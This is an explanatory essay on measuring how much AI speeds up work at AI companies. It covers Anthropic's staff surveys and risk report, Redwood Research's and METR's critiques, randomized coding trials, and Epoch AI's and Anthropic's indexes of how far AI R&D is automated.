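By early 2026, estimates at Anthropic had risen sharply. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that staff estimated the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive. The median was 100%, a doubling, and the mean was 152%. The survey had only 16 respondents, so a single answer of 700% would account for about 44 percentage points of the mean.

In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it later released only to selected partners. The employees compared their output using the model with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. *When AI builds itself* gives the median answer as about four times as much output. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes the spread of answers as wide and gives a geometric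 mean of about four. A geometric mean gives less weight to extreme answers (for answers of 2 and 8, it is 4, while the ordinary mean is 5). Since the median and the geometric mean agree, a few exaggerated answers can't account for the result.

At four times the usual output, a researcher would finish a five-day week's work by mid-morning on Tuesday. With the 50% gain reported in August, she would have finished on Thursday.

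The difference between these two figures doesn't measure how much Claude's help grew in seven months, because the surveys asked different people different questions. The August survey asked engineers and researchers about their productivity in general, and its headline figure was an average. The March poll asked only research teams about their output on particular projects. A better model probably accounts for much of the rise, but these surveys aren't enough to separate its effect from the changes in wording and respondents.

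The phrase about projects respondents would have been working on "regardless" improves on the August survey because it excludes projects they took on only because AI reduced the effort involved. But it doesn't exclude extra work within a project. For example, a researcher who now draws ten charts when three would be enough has produced more output on the same project.

Respondents may also have missed the distinction. METR (2026), reporting on its own survey, describes the March exercise as a Slack poll, and people usually answer questions in a workplace chat quickly. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may be considering how long everything they now do with AI would have taken by hand, which gives a larger number than counting only the tasks they would have done anyway.

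Anthropic expects the true figure for March was "somewhat lower". It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about their biases or exactly what the question meant, and it again cites METR's research on overestimation. It still considers the overall claim plausible and believes a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

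Anthropic checked another kind of staff report more closely. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees made several claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea, and colleagues had mistaken this for a discovery. Anthropic notes that it investigated only the positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had underrated. Even so, people seem to overrate a new model at first, and Mythos Preview was still new when Anthropic ran the poll.

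### What "four times as productive" could mean

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) argues that "productivity uplift" has several meanings, with very different consequences. A 4x uplift could mean that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as making every employee four times faster at everything, from coding to meetings. It could mean that AI is as valuable as having four times as many employees, which would help less because more people need more coordination and some steps must wait for others. Or it could mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, including any work that nobody would have attempted by hand.

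Redwood Research uses the term "serial labor acceleration" for a speedup in the sense of faster employees, and thinks Anthropic's figure was very unlikely to be 4. Its own guess for Mythos Preview is about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It thinks well-informed Anthropic employees who have considered the question would probably give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. These are an outsider's low-confidence guesses, based partly on what it expects insiders would say, so they can't refute a poll of 130 people. But they show how much lower an estimate can be when the question is defined strictly.

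The choice of meaning matters because people use these estimates to judge how fast AI is improving. Redwood Research assumes that the pace of research depends on both labour and the computing power available for experiments. If AI makes employees *L* times as fast and computing power stays the same, the research goes roughly

*R* = *L*^0.55

times as fast. With *L* at 4, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research also assumes that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs account for the rest. Progress as a whole would then be about 1.75 times as fast. With *L* at 1.55, the same formula gives a gain of only about 18%.

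Redwood Research considers any value from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent. Over that range, a true fourfold speed-up of the staff would make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Redwood says that if it came to believe the fourfold figure in the strict sense, it would shorten its median forecast for fully automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

Anthropic agrees that a fourfold gain for individuals doesn't make research four times as fast, and estimates that overall progress has sped up by less than double. Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about what a doubling would take. Anthropic believes staff would have to report an uplift roughly ten times larger, while Redwood Research thinks a little over fivefold would be enough, which is only slightly more than the poll's median. Both could be right if employees who reported "four times" in the poll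 were working at much less than four times their usual speed.

Redwood Research also complained that almost nothing was public about how Anthropic had run the poll. Anthropic has since added details in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### Sixteen answers behind a risk judgement

Anthropic has also used staff opinion to decide whether a model is dangerous. Its February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. By then, Anthropic's models had passed most of the automated tests it had used to rule out such abilities, so the argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains.

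The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest probability on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought replacement almost impossible would have ticked the same box as someone who put the chance at 45%, which is hardly a very low risk.

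Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly given the lower answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its report.

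METR saw several ways the survey could have pushed people towards low answers. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, and an alarming answer may be harder to defend in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher level of danger. In the table with the key question, Anthropic asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had no reason to think the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it had read only summaries of them.

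In a productivity survey, an employee who likes Claude may overstate how much time it saves. The same employee may understate how close Claude is to replacing a colleague, especially if a high estimate could complicate the release of a new model. Staff surveys can therefore make AI look either more or less capable than it is.

METR also objected to drawing the conclusion from the survey, because AI might greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction, and a survey about replacement could miss that speedup.

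METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but removed nothing from it.

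Anthropic asked 18 employees similar questions about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, but this time it didn't hold any. At most five of the 18 gave a high answer, compared with five of 16 in the first round for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model. The survey probably had too few people and too coarse a set of choices to detect the difference.

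Most of the 18 didn't think Mythos Preview could replace even a junior colleague, although research staff said it had quadrupled their output. Respondents said the model was weak at managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own results. A researcher who does these things herself can still get much more done with the model.

### Speed and value

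METR designed a survey to separate how fast people work from how much their work is worth. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, meaning what they, their team or their leaders would find valuable. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

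When AI changes which tasks people choose, their speedup can be much larger than the increase in the value of their work. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI sped up nothing else, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, so the person could truthfully claim to be 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth no more than a day of their usual work, the value of the week's work has risen by at most 10%.

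Engineers' estimates of their own speedup can also understate how much AI helps, because AI sometimes lets people do valuable things that they couldn't have done in any amount of time.

METR asked people about value in three ways, each based on a different comparison. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should also say they could have produced half the value in one, but people's answers to the months and fraction questions differed noticeably, so neither can be a very precise measure of the gain.

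The table puts METR's medians beside Anthropic's results and converts each into time.

| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Typical answer | Implied time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity gain | 50% (average) | 33% |
| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 employees | Productivity gain | 100% (median) | 50% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output on the same kinds of projects | 4 times (median) | 75% |
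| METR, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed | 3 times (median) | 67% |
| METR, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 times (medians) | 29% to 50% |

METR's respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The figures in Anthropic's August survey show a similar rise, from 1.2 in the summer of 2024 to 1.5 in the summer of 2025. The fourfold estimate is well above this trend. This may be partly because few people outside Anthropic could use the model, the question was about output rather than value, and the colleagues were unusually skilled with AI or unusually fond of it. Agreement between the surveys shows only that people in different places hold similar beliefs about AI, and those beliefs could all be wrong in the same way.

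METR looked closely at the seven people who reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could examine published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. In another case, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that they had increased the quantity of work more than its value.

As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of that month's salary. This suggests most respondents sincerely believe the tools help them a good deal. The answers are poor evidence of the size of the gain, because the employer receives most of the benefit and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay.

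The sample is also far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of those who did regularly used Claude Code. METR paid about 70% of the respondents, which may have brought in some people with no strong opinion about AI.

No public survey appears to have put the same questions to employees of several AI companies. OpenAI has reported that its staff share the impression that agents speed up research, and Google's survey of its software engineers mainly covered how they use AI. METR recommends repeating its survey inside the major AI companies, asking about value instead of speed. It would also ask managers and productivity researchers how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become, since they might judge this with less bias. Redwood Research would prefer that an outside organisation run such surveys, and that they draw on employees who have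 thought hard about the definitions rather than a representative sample.

In METR's survey, METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. They may do work that AI helps with less, or they may be overcorrecting because they know about METR's earlier experiment, in which developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR leans weakly towards a third explanation, that knowing about that mistake made its staff's answers more accurate.

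## What controlled experiments found

In METR's experiment of early 2025, the developers who thought AI was saving them time were slower with it. People still cite that result to dispute AI companies' claims about speed, but several other trials found gains. When METR tried to repeat its experiment, so many programmers were unwilling to work without AI that METR couldn't trust the result.

### Why chance matters

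An engineer can't reliably measure how much time AI saves her by comparing tasks she did with it to tasks she did by hand, because she chose which tasks to use it for. If she used AI for routine tasks and did the hard ones herself, the AI tasks would take less time even if AI made no difference.

In a randomized controlled trial, the engineer lists her tasks first, and a coin flip, rather than the engineer, decides which of them she may do with AI. With enough tasks, both groups contain about the same mix of easy and hard work, so any difference in the average time comes from AI or from luck. Researchers usually report how much luck could matter as a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval runs from 10% less time to 10% more, the trial doesn't show whether AI helped.

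*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of developers at Microsoft, notes that controlled experiments can establish causes but differ in how closely their tasks resemble real work. Even with random assignment, the participants may not be typical.

### METR's trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

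Each developer listed real tasks, such as faults to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise the developer had to work without generative AI, including AI autocomplete. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They recorded their screens, submitted their code for the project's usual review, and reported how long they had worked, including any time spent on corrections afterwards.

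The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

Outside experts were even further off. METR described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, who predicted average reductions of 39% and 38%.

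The 19% is smaller than the raw difference between the two groups, which was 34%. By chance, the coin had allowed AI on slightly harder tasks, judging by how long the developers expected them to take by hand. METR corrected for this with a regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β* × *A* + *δ* × log *F*

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast for the task without AI. The effect of allowing AI is *β*, and a value of about 0.17 corresponds to 19% more time. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result couldn't have influenced them.

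The developers' predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). They could tell a long task from a short one, but they were wrong about whether AI would make tasks longer or shorter.

### Where the time went

METR labelled what developers were doing at roughly ten-second intervals in 84 hours of usable screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller proportion of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reading its output, and were idle somewhat more often. Waiting took up only about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9%.

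Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found support for five. One is that the developers were too optimistic about AI and kept using it partly because they thought it was helping. They were free to ignore it whenever it didn't help, so if they had judged it correctly, being allowed to use it should not have slowed them down.

Another explanation for the slowdown is that the developers knew their projects well. The slowdown was larger on kinds of tasks they had often done before and on tasks they could do from memory. AI was more useful when they had to work with something new. One developer, using a version-control feature for the first time, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

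The other three reasons were weaknesses of the AI in this setting. It performed poorly on large and complicated projects, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors had, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay to keep older software working. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and solved it himself.

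METR calls this analysis speculative. The study had only 16 developers, so splitting their tasks into smaller groups leaves too few tasks in each to establish why AI slowed them down.

### The main objections

The slowdown did not clearly depend on experience with Cursor, which only 44% of the developers had used before, although nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those with Cursor experience were slowed about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that expertise might help. After publication, a second developer told METR that he too had long experience with Cursor. He had been slower with AI, and adding his tasks reduced the apparent speedup to roughly zero.

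Developers timed themselves, so they might have reported their times differently for AI tasks than for others. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the developers' reports, so biased self-reporting can't explain the slowdown.

The developers might also have been slower because they did more on each task when AI made extra work easier. Those who said they had done this were slowed less than those who said they hadn't. That is some evidence against the explanation, but it relies on the developers' own judgment of what they would have done without AI.

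Concerns about the size and make-up of the sample are harder to dismiss. Sixteen people can't represent all programmers, and the interval starts just above zero. It widened somewhat when METR accounted for how the results might differ with another 16 developers. Developers who relied heavily on AI may also have declined to take part, since taking part meant giving it up for half their tasks. No one gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he probably wouldn't join another such study.

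After the study, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor. Some said working with AI took less effort, so the developers may have preferred it even if it was slower. That would explain why they kept using the tool, but not why they thought it had saved them time.

### The trials that found gains

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI made programmers faster. In a 2023 trial, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers recruited through a freelancing site to write a basic web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, then mainly an autocomplete tool, took 56% less time. The task was small and self-contained, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

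Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran three much larger experiments inside companies, giving some developers access to Copilot in their normal jobs and comparing them with developers who didn't have it. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises the results for 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks on average. Junior developers gained the most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

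The researchers counted pull requests as completed tasks. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports 12.9% to 21.8% more weekly pull requests at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. Both ranges are below the 26% average, which is therefore a poor guide to the gain at any one employer.

Google ran its own trial in the summer of 2024. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, randomly assigned 96 of the company's software engineers to work with or without three AI features. These completed code as the engineer typed, adapted pasted code to its surroundings, and edited code according to written instructions. The engineers all did the same task, adding a service that recorded messages from an imaginary product. They started from ten unfamiliar files and finished when all the tests passed. The researchers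 took the times from the company's software tools instead of relying on anyone's memory.

The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and the others took 114, a reduction of 16%. A difference this large was unlikely to be luck, according to a test on the logarithms of the times, which gives less weight to a few very slow participants. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues put the reduction at about 21%. The interval around that estimate runs from about 40% less time to 3% more, so the estimate narrowly fails the usual test of statistical significance. The best guess is still a sizeable gain, but Google's study does not establish the 21% figure as fact.

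The adjustment mattered because random assignment can produce uneven groups when each has only 48 people. In the AI group, 44% of engineers usually coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% in the other group. Engineers who coded that much finished about 32% sooner, whichever group they were in. Without the adjustment, the estimated reduction was 26%.

Google's result is close to that of the company experiments. An engineer who needs 21% less time per task can do about 27% more tasks in the same hours, and Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase. The match is partly a coincidence, because the studies measured different things.

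### Why the trials disagree

The trials tested different people on different work, and they didn't all measure the same result.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance-site recruits | A very basic web server | Time | 56% less |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Their normal jobs | Pull requests | 26% more |
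| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | A set task in unfamiliar code | Time | 21% less |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Their own tasks in familiar code | Time | 19% more |

Familiarity with the code explains much of the difference between the Google and METR results. Google's engineers knew the company's tools but had to find their way around new code, and an AI suggestion could save them a search. METR's developers often knew which line to change before they opened the file, and could have made the change themselves in the time it took to describe the problem to an AI and check its answer. This explanation also fits the weak results for senior developers in the company experiments and the larger slowdown on the tasks METR's developers knew best.

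The evidence on experience is less clear in Google's trial, where senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more from AI than junior ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Senior engineers aren't necessarily familiar with the code they work on. One facing ten new files may know better than a junior engineer which suggestions to reject, and still have plenty to learn from them.

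The choice of measure also matters. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which can rise just because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI. But this method couldn't count useful work that developers would only have thought of attempting with AI.

Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and productivity in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*. They found 187 measures across the research, while a typical study used only five. With so many measures, two sound studies of the same tool can easily report opposite results. Wittig and Mailach conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

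The tools may also account for part of the difference. A programmer can ignore a bad autocomplete suggestion in a second, but when an agent makes a mess of six files, someone has to spend much longer working out what it did. The agents of early 2025 were good enough that experienced developers delegated work to them, but they often failed to finish it.

### Why the repeat broke down

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, as developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Many of the new developers worked on smaller or younger projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and gave reasons to distrust them.

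For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The 18% speedup is not directly comparable with the earlier 19% slowdown, which covers all 16 of the original developers rather than only the ten who agreed to return.

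*METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, pointed out that METR considered its data too compromised to give a reliable answer. The post was responding to some people's announcements that METR had now measured an 18% boost, which METR had not claimed.

Refusals distorted the results most. More developers than before said they wouldn't do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks of their own choosing. They were probably the people who gained most from AI, or at least believed they did, so leaving them out makes the measured gain too small.

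Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours alone. Leaving out such tasks also makes the gain look too small. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand, and AI cuts the time for eight of them by 5% and for the other two to one hour each. AI would save 20% of the total time, but if the developer kept those two tasks out of the study, METR would measure a saving of 5%.

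METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer might put up with slow, tedious work for $150 but not for $50, so the lower rate probably kept out more of the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, since some of the new reluctance may be due to lower pay rather than better tools.

Working with several agents at once could have skewed the result in either direction. When a developer starts an agent on one task and turns to another while it runs, it is unclear how much time to count for the first task. Counting the whole period makes AI look slower than it was. If only the minutes of full attention are counted, the total may leave out many short checks on the agent, which makes AI look faster than it was.

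METR (2026) mentions other problems it judged less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the tasks they finished without AI would have been unusually quick, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Others said they now chose tasks that suit agents, so the time saved on those tasks may exceed the gain in the value of their work.

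METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. It thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

Developers who turned down paid work because they couldn't use AI clearly value it. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But these refusals show what developers believe or enjoy, so they can't replace the measurements of speed that they prevented. The developers in the first trial also valued AI, and most of them kept using it after it had slowed them down.

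*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's published data, tried to estimate how much the missing people and tasks might matter. It found that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. For the developer who seemed to gain most, it was 25%.

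TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall time saving to about 20%. TFD chose values that favoured a high figure and doesn't present it as a best guess. The true saving could be even higher, because the calculation relied on tasks that developers were willing to submit and couldn't infer from them a saving as large as finishing a task in two hours instead of 20.

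### Trials without a group that gives up AI

METR considered several ways to address the problem. It could run shorter experiments and pay more, so that fewer developers refused to join. It could assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, because they could have to work without AI for the whole study. It could also return to the older method of giving everyone the same task.

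In November 2026, METR published a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, in which every participant had AI. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

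The design addresses two of the earlier problems. Nobody has to work without AI, so people who depend on it have less reason to decline to take part, and participants can't hold back tasks because METR sets the task. The task is also the kind of work that AI companies' staff do, unlike maintaining an open-source library.

But the pilot measures the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the gain over working without AI. Fable 5 would make people about 3.6 times as fast as working by hand if Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed at this task, but 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had given them no advantage. The figure is also based on participants' active hours, so it may not fully count the time that agents spend working alone.

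The 1.8 figure is an estimate of time saved, not of how much faster the finished scripts ran. In this sort of task, the first improvements often come easily and later ones take much longer, so a slightly better script can count as several hours saved. METR published the pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its full studies, and a single task can't represent research as a whole.

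### What carries over to AI companies

No public trial appears to have tested how much current agents speed up the staff of a leading AI company. Google's trial came closest, but it took place in 2024 and tested tools that mainly suggested or edited code. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used internal performance data, staffing records, surveys and about 15 interviews when it examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. These sources are informative, but none of them involves randomly assigning work.

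Unlike METR's first group, Anthropic's engineers use agents all day, and they have newer models. Both differences should help them. Kwa argues that METR's developers misjudged AI partly because they were new to it, and Anthropic's engineers aren't new to it. METR's own data give that explanation only limited support, since developers with Cursor experience did no better. Better models are a stronger reason to expect a different result, because model developers have worked hard to reduce two of the causes METR identified, unreliable output and trouble with large projects.

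Familiarity with the code may still limit how much AI speeds up some engineers' work. An engineer who has maintained the same part of Google's software for ten years is more like METR's open-source developers than like someone at Anthropic building an internal tool from scratch. A company-wide average could therefore include people who become several times faster and others who gain very little.

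The kind of help AI gives has also changed. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) describes a controlled study in which Chen and colleagues compared assistants like Copilot with more autonomous agents. The agents could complete tasks that people might not have managed alone, and they reduced the effort needed to finish, but users had trouble understanding what the agents had done. Timing a fixed list of tasks would miss some of that benefit, and might also miss any problems that the misunderstanding caused only months later.

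The first trial's most widely applicable finding is the gap between developers' beliefs and their measured speed, because it concerns people rather than a particular model. The gap is a strong reason to doubt staff estimates, including the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll, but it can't be used to correct them. A fourfold gain implies a 75% saving in time. If Anthropic's staff overstated that saving by 39 percentage points, as METR's developers did, the true saving would be 36% and they would be about 1.6 times as fast. If they instead overstated their speed by the same proportion as METR's developers, they would be about 2.7 times as fast. The trial gives no reason to prefer either calculation, and the error could be smaller or larger among people with different tools.

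The 19% slowdown is no longer evidence that AI makes experienced developers slower. Even in 2025, Becker and colleagues warned that it didn't apply to most programmers or to future models, and already had early signs that agents could often write the core of a solution on some of the same projects. Most of the work in the trial took place in February and March of that year, when Claude Code had just been released. Citing the result against a figure for late 2026 means comparing tools more than a year and a half apart.

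The trial remains useful evidence of how counting code can mislead. When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected the task to take without AI, although with so few developers the increase could have been chance. They also took longer to finish those tasks than the ones they did without AI. A company that tracked only the volume of code, or the share that AI wrote, could have reported the same weeks of work as a success.

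## How much research work AI does

In September 2026, two AI companies published more direct evidence of how much of their research AI does, which counts of code and trials of programmers' speed don't measure. Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI R&D, and OpenAI released data on what its researchers ask agents to do. Both drew on a framework that Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published in June.

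### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that people who forecast when AI will automate AI research usually extrapolate something easier to measure. Some use the computing power used in training. Others use METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Epoch AI objects that the time-horizon tests leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

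Economists who track automation in the wider economy start from a list of the tasks in each job. For the United States they generally use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". That task covers nearly everything an AI engineer does, so it can't show which parts of the job AI has taken over.

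Epoch AI used earlier literature and brainstorming to write a narrower list of more than sixty tasks in six phases. The phases are deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating the findings. The "run" phase, for example, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large hardware clusters working and keeping models available to customers.

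Epoch AI tried to split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It took particular care with tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI will do them. It considered organising its list of tasks by stage of model development instead, but some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would then have appeared under several stages.

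Epoch AI also rated how far it thought current AI automated each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic later adopted this scale, labeling the levels AL0 to AL5. The last column below applies each level to an invented case in which a training run starts to go wrong overnight.

| Level | AI's role | What happens to the faulty training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | An engineer finds and fixes the fault without AI |
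| AL1 | Marginal | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up the search through the logs, but the engineer drives it and checks everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | An agent investigates the causes the engineer suspects and writes a fix; she decides what to try next |
| AL4 | Leads | The engineer asks for a working run; the agent finds the cause and repairs it, and she approves the result |
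| AL5 | Autonomous | The agent notices the fault, repairs it and restarts the run |

The agent might write the same code at AL3 and AL4. The levels differ in who decides what to do next, so a company could move a lot of work from one level to the other without changing the share of its code that AI writes.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is blurred because the scale sets no number of corrections that separates them. An agent that the engineer corrects once is probably still leading, whereas if she corrects it ten times, she is directing it closely. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and hopes others will find better ways to assign them.

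Epoch AI also points out that some tasks may disappear instead of being automated. AI systems that can exchange results directly may not need anyone to write a memo summarising them. If future systems make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, a list of human researchers' tasks would not include those methods.

### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index on September 17, 2026. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that this was days after Dario Amodei called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one way to tell whether companies that agreed to slow down were doing so, and says the company would expect its figures to change if the industry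 did coordinate.

To find out what its researchers and engineers do, Anthropic first sampled 20% of the relevant staff in each week of July 2026. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Anthropic then grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of which are at the finest level. Each of these 378 contains about 40 sampled tasks on average. Anthropic's list is roughly six times as detailed as Epoch AI's. It also comes from records of actual work, while Epoch AI had to rely on published accounts and its own ideas of what happens inside an AI company.

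Claude rated the tasks. One copy gathered evidence about how staff carried them out and how much AI took part. A separate copy read the evidence and assigned an automation level, so it couldn't look for evidence to support a rating it had already chosen.

Anthropic classified 26% of its AI R&D in August 2026 as AL4, where Claude leads the work, up from an estimated share of under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.

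These results are consistent with AI writing more than 90% of the code. If Claude writes nearly all the code for an experiment that a researcher designs, directs and interprets, the code counts as Claude's, but the work as a whole is at AL3. The index could therefore still rise after the share of code written by AI had nearly reached 100%.

### How much each task counts

A percentage of "work" depends on how much each task counts, which can matter more than the ratings. Suppose a team has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. Claude leads five of them, and each of those now takes one hour of a person's time, while the other five still take ten hours each. Claude leads 50% of the work if every task counts equally, but about 9% if tasks are weighted by the hours people now spend on them.

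Claude leads 50% of the team's tasks, but only 9% of the work if tasks are weighted by the hours people now spend on them, because the tasks it leads take up five of the team's 55 hours. This weighting would make automation look smaller as it improved, because a task would count for less as people spent less time on it.

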